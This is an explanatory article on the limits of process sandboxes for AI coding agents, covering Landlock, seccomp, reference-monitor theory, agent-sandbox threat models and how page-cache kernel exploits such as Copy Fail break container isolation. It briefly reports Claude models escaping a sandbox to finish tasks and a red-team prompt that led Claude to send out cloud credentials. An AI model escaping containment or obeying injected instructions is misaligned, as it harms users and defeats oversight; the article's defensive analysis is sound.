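# Limits of application sandboxes for AI agents: kernel exploits, side channels and tampered configuration files

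## What an application sandbox does and what it relies on

An application sandbox is a set of restrictions that an operating system enforces on one program, and on every program it starts, while the rest of the machine runs as usual. The restrictions usually cover which files the program may read or write and which network addresses it may contact. Web browsers have confined parts of themselves this way for years, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now do the same. These agents use a language model to read a software project, edit its files and run commands on the developer's own computer. OpenAI says that the operating system launches each command Codex runs with reduced permissions, and that every process the command starts inherits those restrictions.

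The host is the machine and user account outside the sandbox. A sandbox escape occurs when sandboxed code affects the host in a way the sandbox should have prevented.

### Why agents that run code need one

A program normally has all the rights of the person who started it, so an agent that a developer launches can read the developer's passwords and delete the developer's files. Nobody knows in advance which commands the agent will run. In the typical workload that *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes, an agent runs shell commands that the model has just written, scripts newly downloaded from a package registry, and plugins of unknown origin. No human has reviewed most of this code, and the agent sometimes runs dozens of short commands a minute.

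A model can cause damage by mistake, either by misreading a situation and running a destructive command or by finding a route to its goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. An attacker can also plant instructions in the web pages, files or tool output that an agent reads, and the model may then follow them. This attack is called prompt injection.

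The instructions can even arrive through the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary-looking setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. In 25 reruns of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Results from a single prompt don't establish a general failure rate, but they do show why Anthropic relies on the agent's environment for protection in such cases, because a filter on the model's behavior has little to detect when the request comes from the user.

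Coding tools first handled risky steps by asking permission before each one. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's engineers found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. A sandbox lets the agent work without asking as long as it stays inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Fewer prompts make the tool more convenient, but whether the developer is also safer depends on whether the boundary holds.

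### Processes, privilege and system calls

A process is a running program with its own region of memory. On its own, it can do little more than compute. To open a file, contact a server or start another process, it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full privileges. The processor enforces this separation by running ordinary programs in a restricted mode and switching to the privileged mode only at entry points that the kernel has set up. A program's request through one of these entry points is called a system call.

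A process's privileges are the rights the kernel attaches to it, which depend mostly on the user account it runs under. The administrator's account, root, has nearly all of them. In privilege escalation, a program gains rights that nobody gave it, usually root's.

A sandbox like the ones Claude Code and Codex use adds further checks after the kernel receives a system call and before it carries the call out. These checks cover only what passes through them, and they run inside the same kernel that serves every other program on the machine.

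### The building blocks on Linux and macOS

Landlock is the Linux mechanism closest to what most people expect of a sandbox. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation, describes how a process restricts itself in three steps. The process first declares which kinds of action the kernel should deny by default, such as reading files or opening network connections. It then adds exceptions for particular folders and network ports, and finally applies the whole set to itself. From then on it can tighten its restrictions but never remove them, and its children inherit them. A child can add another layer of rules, and the kernel then allows an action only if every layer permits it. An ordinary user can do all of this without an administrator's help.

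Salaün lists gaps in Landlock. It does not cover files that the process opened before the restrictions took effect, and it cannot yet block some minor operations, such as looking up a file's size and date. A sandboxed program may therefore learn that a secret file exists even if it cannot read it.

The second Linux mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls by their number and raw arguments. If a program never needs to load a kernel module, for example, its launcher can have the kernel reject that call. The filter cannot follow pointers, though, and a program names the file it wants to open by pointing to text in its own memory, so seccomp cannot filter by file name. This restriction is deliberate, because another thread could change the text between the check and the use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."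 The filter's purpose is to reduce the amount of kernel code that a hostile program can reach.

Namespaces change what a process can see. According to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, a namespace makes processes appear to have their own isolated copy of a global resource, such as the network or the file tree. Bubblewrap, which both Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, builds its sandboxes out of namespaces. It can give a command a file tree with most folders read-only, or a network with nothing attached to it. In *Landlock*, an earlier article on Landlock's design, Salaün objects that namespaces were built to create views, not to control access, and that letting ordinary users create them has been a continuing source of security problems.

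Because of that objection, Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap by default from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation tells users to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the corresponding page for Codex, describes a setting that lifts the restriction for the whole system. Using that setting to confine the agent can expose more of the kernel to every other program on the machine.

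Apple's Seatbelt is the equivalent on macOS. Its rules cover network access and files, which they identify by matching patterns against file paths. Seatbelt comes with the operating system, so neither agent requires the user to install anything.

### Whose kernel answers the system call

Process sandboxes are one of several ways to isolate an agent. Product names in this area are confusing, but you can sort the products by which kernel handles the confined program's system calls.

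A program in a process sandbox uses the host's kernel. So does one in a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. Docker's ordinary containers share the host's kernel even though they have their own files and libraries and can look like separate machines. A user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the sandboxed program's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's virtualization features isolate from the host.

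| Arrangement | Example | Kernel that answers | Start-up, per Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Sandlock | the host's | about 6 ms |
| Process sandbox | bubblewrap | the host's | about 30 ms |
| Container | Docker, without root | the host's | about 300 ms |
| User-space kernel | gVisor | mostly gVisor | about 200 ms |
| MicroVM | Firecracker | the virtual machine's own | about 100 ms |

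The times are rough and come from the developers of Sandlock, the fastest entry. They still show why process sandboxes are attractive on a developer's machine, where an agent may start a new command every second or two. But Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

Vendors use different sandboxes in different settings. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat service in gVisor, confines Claude Code with bubblewrap or Seatbelt, and gives Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, a full virtual machine. Docker now also sells a microVM product for agents. By design, the agent has root privileges inside the virtual machine but no direct path to most of the host.

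### A refused read, step by step

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests inside a Landlock sandbox and may write only in the workspace, which is the project folder. A test from a third-party package tries to open the developer's private SSH key, the file that proves the developer's identity to remote servers. The key is in the home folder, outside the workspace.

Before then, the computer's firmware had loaded a boot loader, which loaded a kernel with Landlock switched on. (A kernel can contain Landlock but start with it switched off.) Later the agent's launcher, which runs outside the sandbox, read a settings file in which the developer had listed the workspace and the system's libraries as the folders that commands may read. The launcher turned the list into Landlock rules and applied them to a new process, which became the test runner.

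When the test makes its system call, the processor switches to privileged mode and enters the kernel. The seccomp filter lets the request through, since every test suite has to open files. Landlock then checks along the path to the key for a rule that grants reading. There is none, so the kernel returns a "permission denied" error and the contents of the key never enter the test's memory.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of this sort on Sandlock, which combines Landlock with seccomp, and all ten gave the results the rules required. Reads outside the permitted folders failed and reads inside them succeeded. The checks used only simple requests and did not include attacks on the kernel.

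The example also depends on a rule that a developer may never have written. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and according to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can then read the entire computer by default, including credential files. Under those defaults the test can read the key, but it cannot contact a server that the user has not approved. Anthropic's 2025 statement that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys" relied mostly on that network limit. The limit is weaker protection than blocking the read, because the test can print the key, and its output goes back to an agent whose web tools run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules. For the kernel to block the read, the user has to add a rule against reading the key, which Claude Code and Codex both support.

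### The trusted computing base

For the read to fail, all of these had to behave correctly:

- the processor, which kept the test in restricted mode and the kernel's memory out of its reach;
- the firmware and boot loader, which started the kernel that the developer believed was running;
- the kernel, including the parts that have nothing to do with Landlock, since a fault in any of them can give an attacker control of the rest;
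- the launcher, which applied the rules before the test began and did not hand it a file that was already open;
- the settings file, which still held the developer's rules.

Security engineers call such a list the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee relies on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. The list includes neither the model nor the test. Even if an attacker fools the model completely, the kernel will still block the read, which is the main argument for sandboxing an agent.

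Designers disagree about what else a sandbox should rely on. Landlock cannot filter actions by web address or command arguments, so Sandlock passes those decisions to a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox. Salaün had warned against relying on such helpers, because the guarantee then depends on the helper as well as the kernel, and the two can interpret a request differently. Wang and Zheng address part of this problem by having the supervisor act on its own copy of a network request, which the sandboxed program cannot change after the check, but the supervisor is still part of the trusted computing base.

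They also differ over what a launcher should do when something the sandbox relies on is missing. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports and carry on. Sandlock refuses to start on a kernel that is too old. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing, though an administrator can make it exit instead. Salaün's advice makes sense for a developer confining a program that he wrote and mostly trusts, where some protection is better than none. It suits an agent less well, since the user may have stopped reading permission requests because a sandbox was supposed to be there.

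A microVM changes what the sandbox relies on. A fault in the virtual machine's own kernel no longer exposes the host directly, but isolation now depends on the software that runs the virtual machine and on the processor's virtualization features. The agent can also still affect the host through shared files. By default, Docker lets the agent edit the real workspace, and it warns that some files there, such as Git hooks (commands that the version-control tool Git runs automatically at set moments), will later run on the host.

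Each limit of the sandbox follows from an entry on the list. A kernel bug can let a sandboxed program use a permitted system call to gain full privileges, after which the sandbox's rules no longer restrict it. A processor can leak the key through a timing side channel, without any program attempting a read that the kernel could refuse. If sandboxed code can alter the settings file or a hook, the launcher may apply the attacker's rules the next time it starts, or run the attacker's command outside the sandbox. If someone has tampered with the start-up process, the kernel that reports Landlock as running may not be the one the developer installed.

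## What theory and published threat models exclude

Security researchers worked out most of the standards for judging a sandbox in the 1970s and 1980s, when the untrusted program usually belonged to another user of a shared computer. With these standards you can say exactly which guarantee a kernel exploit, a rewritten settings file or a timing leak breaks. They also help in reading published threat models, in which designers of agent sandboxes state what they assume an attacker can do and which attacks they do not try to stop.

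### The reference monitor

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that held secrets while also running programs for people who had no right to see them. Anderson proposed sending every attempt to reach data through a single mechanism that compares the attempt with a list of permissions. He called this idea a reference monitor and set three conditions for anything that implements it:

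- Programs always invoke it, so no route to the data avoids the check.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it checks cannot change it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Landlock plays this role for files in the example of the test that tries to read an SSH key. Ensuring that programs always invoke the check is hard even for a designer who controls the whole operating system. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental system. The gateway checks the calls that agents make to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting the two. Son first claimed that it covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. In a revised version, he withdrew that claim, rebuilt the test and counted 59 paths. The gateway checks 43 of them, and ten need no check because they only read descriptions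 or touch nothing the gateway protects. The other six are system calls that reach protected resources and are not yet checked. Agents on Anima OS normally run in an inner sandbox that cannot issue system calls directly, which limits the exposure. The revised count covers only the paths that Son's test enumerated.

Son also shows how easily a design can fail to be tamper-proof. Many products check an agent's actions with a software library that the agent's own program loads. Because the library shares the program's memory and rights, the program can skip the check, replace it, or change its verdict from "refuse" to "allow" before anything acts on it, even if the library has no bugs. Moving the check into the kernel solves the problem as long as the kernel is not compromised.

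A kernel exploit breaks the tamper-proof condition directly, because Landlock's code and active rules both sit in kernel memory, where a program that gains the kernel's privileges can rewrite either. Altering the rules file breaks the same condition before the kernel loads the rules, even though the kernel's code is intact and still checks every access. Landlock prevents a running process from loosening its restrictions, but this doesn't protect the file from which the launcher reads the next set of rules. To be useful, the condition has to cover the rules wherever they are stored, as well as the code that applies them.

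Designers of agent sandboxes seldom try to meet the condition on size. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, but it relies on Linux, which has tens of millions, although any one machine runs only part of them. The Anima OS kernel has about 194,000 lines. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer that controls an agent's access to its model, tools and stored memory. The paper describes the layer as an external reference monitor that agents cannot bypass, but does not claim that the layer's trusted computing base is small, and leaves formal verification to later work.

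A side-channel attack can work even when a reference monitor meets all three of Anderson's conditions, because the monitor checks only access requests and the hostile test never requests access to the key. The test times its own permitted memory accesses and uses those timings to infer what another program did with the key.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson addressed leaks of this sort in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer might give private data to a program that somebody else wrote and want to stop the program from passing the data on to its author. File permissions aren't enough, because the program has to read the data to do its job. A developer has the same problem when an agent reads a private repository in order to repair it.

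Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is somewhere the program can write the data for its author to read, such as a shared file. A legitimate channel is output that the program is supposed to produce, in which it can hide the data. His example was the bill for the service, because the program can set the amount to encode a message and its author sees the bill. Covert channels are effects that nobody designed for communication. For instance, the program might alternate between heavy computation and idling while a second program measures how much the machine slows down and reads the message bit by bit.

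In a covert channel, the sender cooperates with the receiver, whereas a side channel leaks secrets from a program that was not designed to reveal them. Defences against the two overlap because both depend on one program's activity having an effect that another program can measure.

Sandlock is a modern example of Lampson's problem. It can split an agent's task into two stages joined by a pipe, where the first stage has private data but no network access and the second has network access but no private data. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock limits what each stage may do but not what the first stage writes into the pipe, so the pipe is still a legitimate channel. If both stages ran hostile code, they would also have a covert channel, since they can share a processor and one can time the effects of the other. Removing the pipe would not close that covert channel.

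To counter covert channels, Lampson proposed making the confined program's outside effects match a pattern the customer had fixed in advance. The system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic to do this. He recognised that the overhead could be too high and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit the rate of leakage instead.

### Noninterference, and a proof without a clock

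Lampson described leaks by example. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in general terms what it means for a system to have no leaks, a property called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see.

To write this as a formula, take any sequence of actions α by everyone on the machine. Let purge(α) be the same sequence with the secret group's actions deleted, run(α) the state that the machine reaches after α, and view(s) everything the observer can see in state s. Noninterference requires that, for every α,

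view(run(α)) = view(run(purge(α)))

If the two sides are always equal, the observer sees the same thing whether the secret group was active or absent, and so learns nothing about it. This standard is so demanding that Landlock violates it just by not hiding file dates. One program can change a file in its own folder, and another program without permission to read that folder can see the new date. The second program's view differs depending on whether the first made the change, so noninterference fails even though no program read a forbidden file.

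The proof's scope depends on what the mathematical model includes in the observer's view. A typical kernel model treats a memory read as one step that returns a value. A physical processor completes the read faster if the value is already in its cache, but the model represents the cached and uncached cases as the same state. The equation can therefore hold for every sequence of actions in the model even when a program with a clock can tell the real runs apart. The proof is correct, but only for a machine without caches or a clock.

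The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel built for formal verification. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Toby Murray and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. For a suitably configured system, the proof rules out leaks through state the model describes, including those caused by programming errors in the C code. It assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct, and Murray and colleagues state that it does not cover timing channels.

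In *Time Protection* (2019), Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and colleagues tried to prevent timing leaks by extending seL4 so that one program's activity would not affect another's speed. The extended kernel divides the shared cache between programs, clears other processor state when it switches programs, and pads each switch to a fixed length. How well this works depends on the hardware. Ge, Yarom and Gernot Heiser had reported in *No Security Without Time Protection* (2018) that mainstream processors gave the operating system no way to clear all the state that leaks.

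Heiser, Gerwin Klein and Murray then argued in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that time protection could be proved by showing that the kernel divides or resets every piece of hardware state that can affect timing, and that it pads the switches. The proof would not require knowing how long each memory access takes. This turns a question about time into one about state, which proofs handle well. But manufacturers would have to disclose which hidden state their processors have, and the proof would depend on that description being accurate. When Claude Code and Codex run on Linux, their sandboxes depend on a kernel that has neither time protection of this kind nor a comparable proof.

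### What five designs declare out of scope

Theory thus gives designers good reasons to exclude some attacks from their security claims, and recent papers on agent sandboxes do so in different ways. Sandlock confines a process with the host's own kernel, AgentKernel adds a security layer above the host's kernel, and Governed MCP builds its gateway into a new kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) runs a coding agent on a Mac inside a microVM. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and the supervisor that checks it in separate virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host.

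| Design | Kernel exploits | Side channels | Physical and hardware attacks | Other declared limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (Wang and Zheng) | out of scope | out of scope | no mention | local attackers who already have privileges; deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources |
| AgentKernel (Zou and colleagues) | out of scope for the host's kernel | out of scope, including timing and power use | physical attacks out of scope | bad decisions by the model that break no rule |
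| Governed MCP (Son) | out of scope | out of scope for tool delays and argument sizes | out of scope | a malicious safety model; arguments that change after the check; agents colluding through shared memory |
| SideKernel (Prasakis) | agent has full privileges inside the microVM; no mention of flaws in the virtual-machine software | no mention | no mention | no list of exclusions; protects only host files outside the shared folder |
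| Airlock (Abdollahi and colleagues) | covers the agent's kernel and the host's; trusts the supervisor's | reduces some; timing and processor channels remain | out of scope | denial of service; wrong output; misuse of permitted remote services |

None of the five claims to close side channels. Abdollahi and colleagues are the most explicit, listing the ones that remain. For example, an agent working with a hostile host could send signals by timing its accesses to virtual devices. Prasakis does not mention side channels, so readers cannot tell whether he considered them.

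The kernel column follows from the architecture, because if the checks run in a kernel or depend on one, the designer has to trust that kernel. Airlock can treat the agent's kernel as hostile because its checks run elsewhere, but the supervisor's virtual machine also runs Linux, and Abdollahi and colleagues trust that copy. The agent can reach it only through a narrow interface, which makes an attack harder but doesn't make the kernel any smaller.

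None of the five threat-model sections lists a rewritten rules file as an exclusion. Airlock takes its rules only from inside the supervisor's virtual machine and assumes that they arrive by an authenticated route. AgentKernel fixes an agent's maximum permissions in a signed credential, and later policies can only narrow them. Wang and Zheng trust the agent software that gives Sandlock its policy, so if an attacker has altered a settings file which that software reads, Sandlock will correctly enforce the altered rules. Prasakis accepts that an agent may change or destroy anything in the shared project folder, but he doesn't discuss files there that a program on the host might later run or use as configuration.

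### When an exclusion is sound

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) judges such gaps by the rule that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The paper covers controlled environments for testing AI systems, from robot simulators to environments for tool-using agents. Which evidence is needed depends on the claim. If a developer claims only that an agent cannot delete the home folder by mistake, side channels don't matter. But if the claim is that hostile code cannot learn a secret key, a sandbox whose designer excludes side channels cannot support it without help from another layer.

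By this standard, some exclusions are harmless. Wang and Zheng exclude local attackers who already have privileges, who don't need to escape a sandbox. They also exclude deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources, but they name cgroups as the stronger protection against it. Cgroups are a Linux feature that limits what a group of processes can consume, and an administrator can add them.

Sandlock's exclusion of kernel vulnerabilities is harder to assess. The microVM that the Sandlock paper recommends for hostile customers' programs would cover most of the gap. But Sandlock is built for a developer's workstation, where there is usually no outer layer and the developer's keys are on the same machine. Under its threat model, the sandboxed process may run code influenced by an attacker, and such code can attack the kernel. The remaining defenses are patching the kernel promptly and a filter that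 blocks some system calls. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for careless code written by a model, but it is less reasonable for a malicious package, which may contain a kernel exploit.

In Governed MCP, when several parts of an agent run at once, one of them can change what a tool's argument refers to after the gateway has approved it. Son excludes this race and suggests capturing the arguments for each tool, as Sandlock's supervisor already does for network requests.

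Son's treatment of Spectre is less convincing. Spectre attacks exploit speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions to run next, runs them early, and discards the results if the guess is wrong. Son says that Anima OS reduces the risk because it serves a single tenant, so no other customer's data shares the machine's memory, though he adds that this does not formally rule the attacks out. But single tenancy does little to protect the kernel's own secrets from the agent, which runs on the same processor.

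AgentKernel shows how an exclusion can mislead. Zou and colleagues exclude compromise of the host's kernel from their threat model, yet they state that no process a tool starts can make a system call outside its permitted list, however malicious the tool. That guarantee holds only if the kernel is not compromised. They then argue that, because the boundary cannot be bypassed, operators can give agents wider permissions. An operator who does so has more to lose from the attacks that the threat model excludes.

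Abdollahi and colleagues handle failed assumptions better because they plan for them. If an attacker takes over Airlock's supervisor, its rules no longer hold, but records already copied to an outside ledger remain intact. If the agent finds a network route around the supervisor, it still cannot reach the user's credentials.

### What the deployer has to supply

Designers can reasonably defend these exclusions by arguing that no single mechanism can provide every guarantee. Zou and colleagues use this argument to explain why AgentKernel has four parts. Proving an agent's identity requires cryptography, spotting a malicious instruction requires classification, tracking where a memory came from requires information-flow methods, and controlling a tool requires checking its actions. Each of these fails in a different way. Son applies similar reasoning to his exclusions and names mechanisms that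 would cover them, including a formally verified kernel, a start-up process that can prove what it loaded, and padding that makes operations take constant time.

The seL4 proofs support this view, since even they depend on hardware and start-up code that they do not cover. But a division of labour works only if somebody does the remaining work, and the papers leave most of it to whoever deploys the sandbox. Zou and colleagues' central assumption is that an agent cannot bypass AgentKernel. An agent can do so if it keeps a password, a direct path to the files or another connection to its tools, and they explicitly make the deployer responsible for removing these. An agent that runs with the developer's own rights has the first two from the start. AgentKernel's control of system calls also depends on eBPF, a Linux feature with only limited support on macOS and Windows, so deployers there would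 need an equally strong substitute.

The deployer of a coding agent is often a single developer, and an informal survey by Prasakis suggests that many developers add no isolation of their own. Of the 80 respondents, mostly engineers, 68 used AI coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 were running their agents in an isolated environment, and 35 had never done so. Of those 35, 21 had never considered isolation, and seven said the sandbox built into their coding agent was enough. The respondents were unusually aware of security, so Prasakis expects isolation to be less common in general use.

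## Kernel vulnerabilities taken apart

The Linux kernel does not isolate Landlock from the rest of its code, such as sound card drivers and obscure network protocols, so a bug in any of that code can undo the sandbox's rules. Containers have the same weakness. Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* explains that the kernel treats a container as an ordinary process with a few extra pointers to namespaces and cgroups. Edera sells isolation products, but this part of its argument is a factual description of Linux.

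The kernel keeps its record of each process, including the process's user account and Landlock restrictions, in memory that all kernel code can access. An attacker who can write to that memory can change the account to root or delete the restrictions, and the kernel's later checks will still run but will use the false information.

GhostLock, listed as CVE-2026-43499 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, lets an attacker run code as root on the host, even from inside a container. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, the fault lies in a helper function that another part of the kernel reused for a purpose its developers had not intended. The function clears the wrong pointer, which leaves the kernel with a reference to memory it has already freed and used for something else. An attacker can exploit that reference to gain root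 access. Nebula Security, which found the flaw, says its exploit works 97% of the time.

Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia became public within two weeks in April and May 2026. Each lets an attacker make the kernel write to a file that the attacker only has permission to read, without altering the kernel's own data.

### The page cache

Disks are slow, so the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. Each page is a block that usually holds 4 kilobytes. Programs that read the same file normally share the same cached pages. The kernel also runs programs from these pages, so anyone who can change the cached copy of a program can change what the machine executes.

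The kernel checks permissions when a program opens a file, and it refuses writes from a program that opened the file only for reading. But kernel code that already holds a reference to a cached page of the file can write to that page directly, without going through these checks.

The kernel uses two optimizations that are safe separately but dangerous in combination. To avoid copying data, it lets a program send a file into a pipe or socket by reference, so the receiving code gets the cached page itself. To save memory, it encrypts and decrypts data in place, overwriting the input with the result. If the receiving code decrypts a page that belongs to a file in this way, the output overwrites the file's cached data. Kim (2026), who discovered Dirty Frag, attributes both of its flaws to this combination.

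### How three changes produced Copy Fail

The Copy Fail vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431) developed through changes that kernel developers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, according to *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), the account published by the team that found the flaw.

In 2011, kernel developers added a routine for IPsec, a set of protocols that encrypts network traffic. The routine used the caller's output memory as scratch space to rearrange a few bytes. This was harmless at the time because only kernel code called the routine.

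In 2015, AF_ALG, a kind of socket that connects to the kernel's cryptographic code instead of a network, made this type of cryptography available to ordinary programs. Programs could now pass in file pages by reference. A rewrite that same year moved one of the routine's scratch writes to just past the end of the permitted output. The kernel still kept file pages in a separate list of inputs that it only read, so the stray write reached only the caller's own memory.

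The 2017 change made the operation work in place by attaching the last part of the input list to the end of the output list. That part could consist of cached file pages, and the stray write now went into them.

As a result, an ordinary user could change four chosen bytes at a time in the cached copy of any readable file. Im's team altered the cached copy of su, a program that always runs with root privileges, and became root on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE with the same 732-byte script. The kernel never marked the cached page as changed, so the file on disk stayed intact and tools that compare files on disk with known good copies found nothing. The fix removes the 2017 optimisation and keeps inputs and outputs separate again.

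The flaw went unnoticed for nearly nine years. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* suggests that reviewers missed it because they look mainly for cryptographic mistakes in this code and seldom ask where a piece of memory came from. A harmless old defect can also become exploitable when other code changes. SecPod's *CVE-2026-64531 OVSwrap Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation* describes a defect in the kernel's virtual network switch that had existed for about 13 years. It became exploitable only in March 2025, when an unrelated change removed a size limit.

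### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the code that receives network packets. The kernel can build a packet that refers to a file's cached pages instead of containing a copy of them. In both flaws, the receiving code decrypts such a packet in place, writing the result over the cached pages. CVE-2026-43284 is in ESP, the part of IPsec that encrypts packets, and affects kernels from January 2017 onwards. CVE-2026-43500 is in RxRPC, a protocol that the AFS network file system uses, and dates from June 2023.

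A program can reach the ESP flaw only if it can create a namespace, which Ubuntu often prevents. The RxRPC flaw does not require a namespace, but it does require the RxRPC module, a separately loadable part of the kernel that most distributions leave out and Ubuntu loads by default. An attacker with exploits for both flaws can therefore become root on every major distribution that Kim tested.

According to Mondoo (2026), the upstream fix marks pages that arrive by reference as shared. Code that later handles the packet can detect the mark and make a private copy before writing.

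This repair works only if the kernel keeps the "shared" mark, and Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) showed that it sometimes didn't. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, a disclosure that James (2026) forwarded to other security engineers, describes another flaw in the IPsec code, this time where it runs over TCP. According to the title of the attached patch, the kernel lost the mark when it merged pieces of packets. The decryption code then treated a file's pages as private memory, so an attacker could change the cached file one byte at a time. The patch preserves the mark during merging.

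Older flaws in this family were harder to exploit. Dirty COW (2016) was in the code for copy-on-write, in which processes share a memory page until one of them writes to it and gets its own copy. Exploiting it required precise timing, often took several attempts, and sometimes crashed the machine. Dirty Pipe (2022) also allowed writes into cached read-only files, but only on certain kernel versions.

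| Flaw | Made public | Code at fault | What an attacker needed besides an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty COW | 2016 | copy-on-write | luck with timing |
| Dirty Pipe | 2022 | pipes | one of certain kernel versions |
| Copy Fail | 29 April 2026 | cryptographic sockets | an AF_ALG socket, which most systems allowed |
| Dirty Frag, ESP half | 7 May 2026 | IPsec | permission to create a namespace |
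| Dirty Frag, RxRPC half | 7 May 2026 | RxRPC | the RxRPC module, which Ubuntu loads by default |
| Fragnesia | 13 May 2026 | IPsec over TCP | permission to create a namespace |

Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* covers the third of these vulnerabilities, and a fourth, DirtyDecrypt (CVE-2026-31635), was circulating before the article was finished. The article predicts that more will follow. That seems right, because each fix closed one path to the page cache, and the kernel still has no general rule that stops its own code from writing to a page it should only read.

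### Why a read-only mount does not help

A read-only mount makes the kernel refuse requests to write to the files under it. This doesn't stop a page-cache attack, because the program requests only a decryption and the write happens inside the kernel as a side effect.

Containers are exposed because they share files more than they appear to. A container's file tree is built from layers, and when two containers on one machine use the same layer, the kernel normally stores and caches its files once. A container that changes one of these files in the ordinary way first gets a private copy. Copy Fail skips that step and changes the cached page read by all containers using that layer. A second article, Im's *Copy Fail* (2026), demonstrated this with a compromised container and a payments service that had a different name and purpose but used the same Python layer. After the attack, the service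 loaded the altered Python code. In *copy.fail*, obormot worked out a separate escape on another container platform and confirmed that containers with a common layer share the cached pages of every file in it.

A read-only mount even helped expose the host. The program runc starts containers and runs as root outside them. After a flaw in 2019 let a container overwrite runc, its developers first gave each container a temporary copy of the program. They later replaced the copy with a read-only mount of the host's own file, because sharing the cached pages saved memory. The mount protected the file against ordinary writes, but it put the cached pages of a root program within reach of a container using Copy Fail. Im used those pages to take over a host in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. gVisor and microVMs keep a separate page cache, which blocked this attack, although virtual machines have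 had their own escapes, such as SharedRoot and PwnEscape.

A coding agent's process sandbox shares even more with the host than a container does. When bubblewrap mounts the system folders read-only for a command, the command reads the host's actual files and shares their cached pages with every other program on the machine.

The published demonstration with su would probably not give an attacker root inside such a sandbox. Bubblewrap sets a flag that stops a process from gaining rights by running programs like su, and Landlock requires the same flag from ordinary users. But the altered page is also visible outside the sandbox. If the developer or a system service later runs the altered file, the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox with the developer's or service's rights. Im writes that many readers mistook the su demonstration for the whole attack.

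Rules against reading offer some protection against Copy Fail, which works only on files the caller can read. They can protect a credentials file, but not the system's shared libraries, because nearly every command needs to read those.

### What a filter can close

Seccomp and similar filters are meant to shrink the kernel's attack surface, the part of its code that a hostile program can reach. But a default container profile has to suit almost any program, so it allows the system calls for handling files, starting threads and creating sockets.

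Until version 29.4.3, Docker's default profile also let a container create AF_ALG sockets, which Docker (2026) acknowledges was all that Copy Fail required. This seemed easy to fix because very few programs in containers use AF_ALG, and Docker's engineers blocked it in the seccomp profile in version 29.4.2. They then had to deal with an older system call that creates sockets for 32-bit programs. That call passes only a pointer to its arguments, so seccomp could allow or block the call as a whole but could not block only the AF_ALG requests.

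The engineers blocked the call because they assumed few programs still used it. This broke networking in many 32-bit programs, including ones written in Go and ones that run games. But leaving the call open was unsafe, because 64-bit programs can use it too.

Version 29.4.3 restored the older call and moved the block to AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems that can act when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call requested it. The 32-bit path stays open on a machine with neither system, according to Docker's own explanation, even though Docker tells users that they are safe with either the new version or a patched kernel. Moby's *docker-v29.4.3*, the release notes for the open-source project behind Docker Engine, adds that the SELinux protection works only with an option that is off by default. In September, Docker reported in its release notes (2026) that it had closed the same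 32-bit path for AF_VSOCK, a socket type that containers could use to communicate with virtual machines on the host. The seccomp profile had long blocked AF_VSOCK on the direct path.

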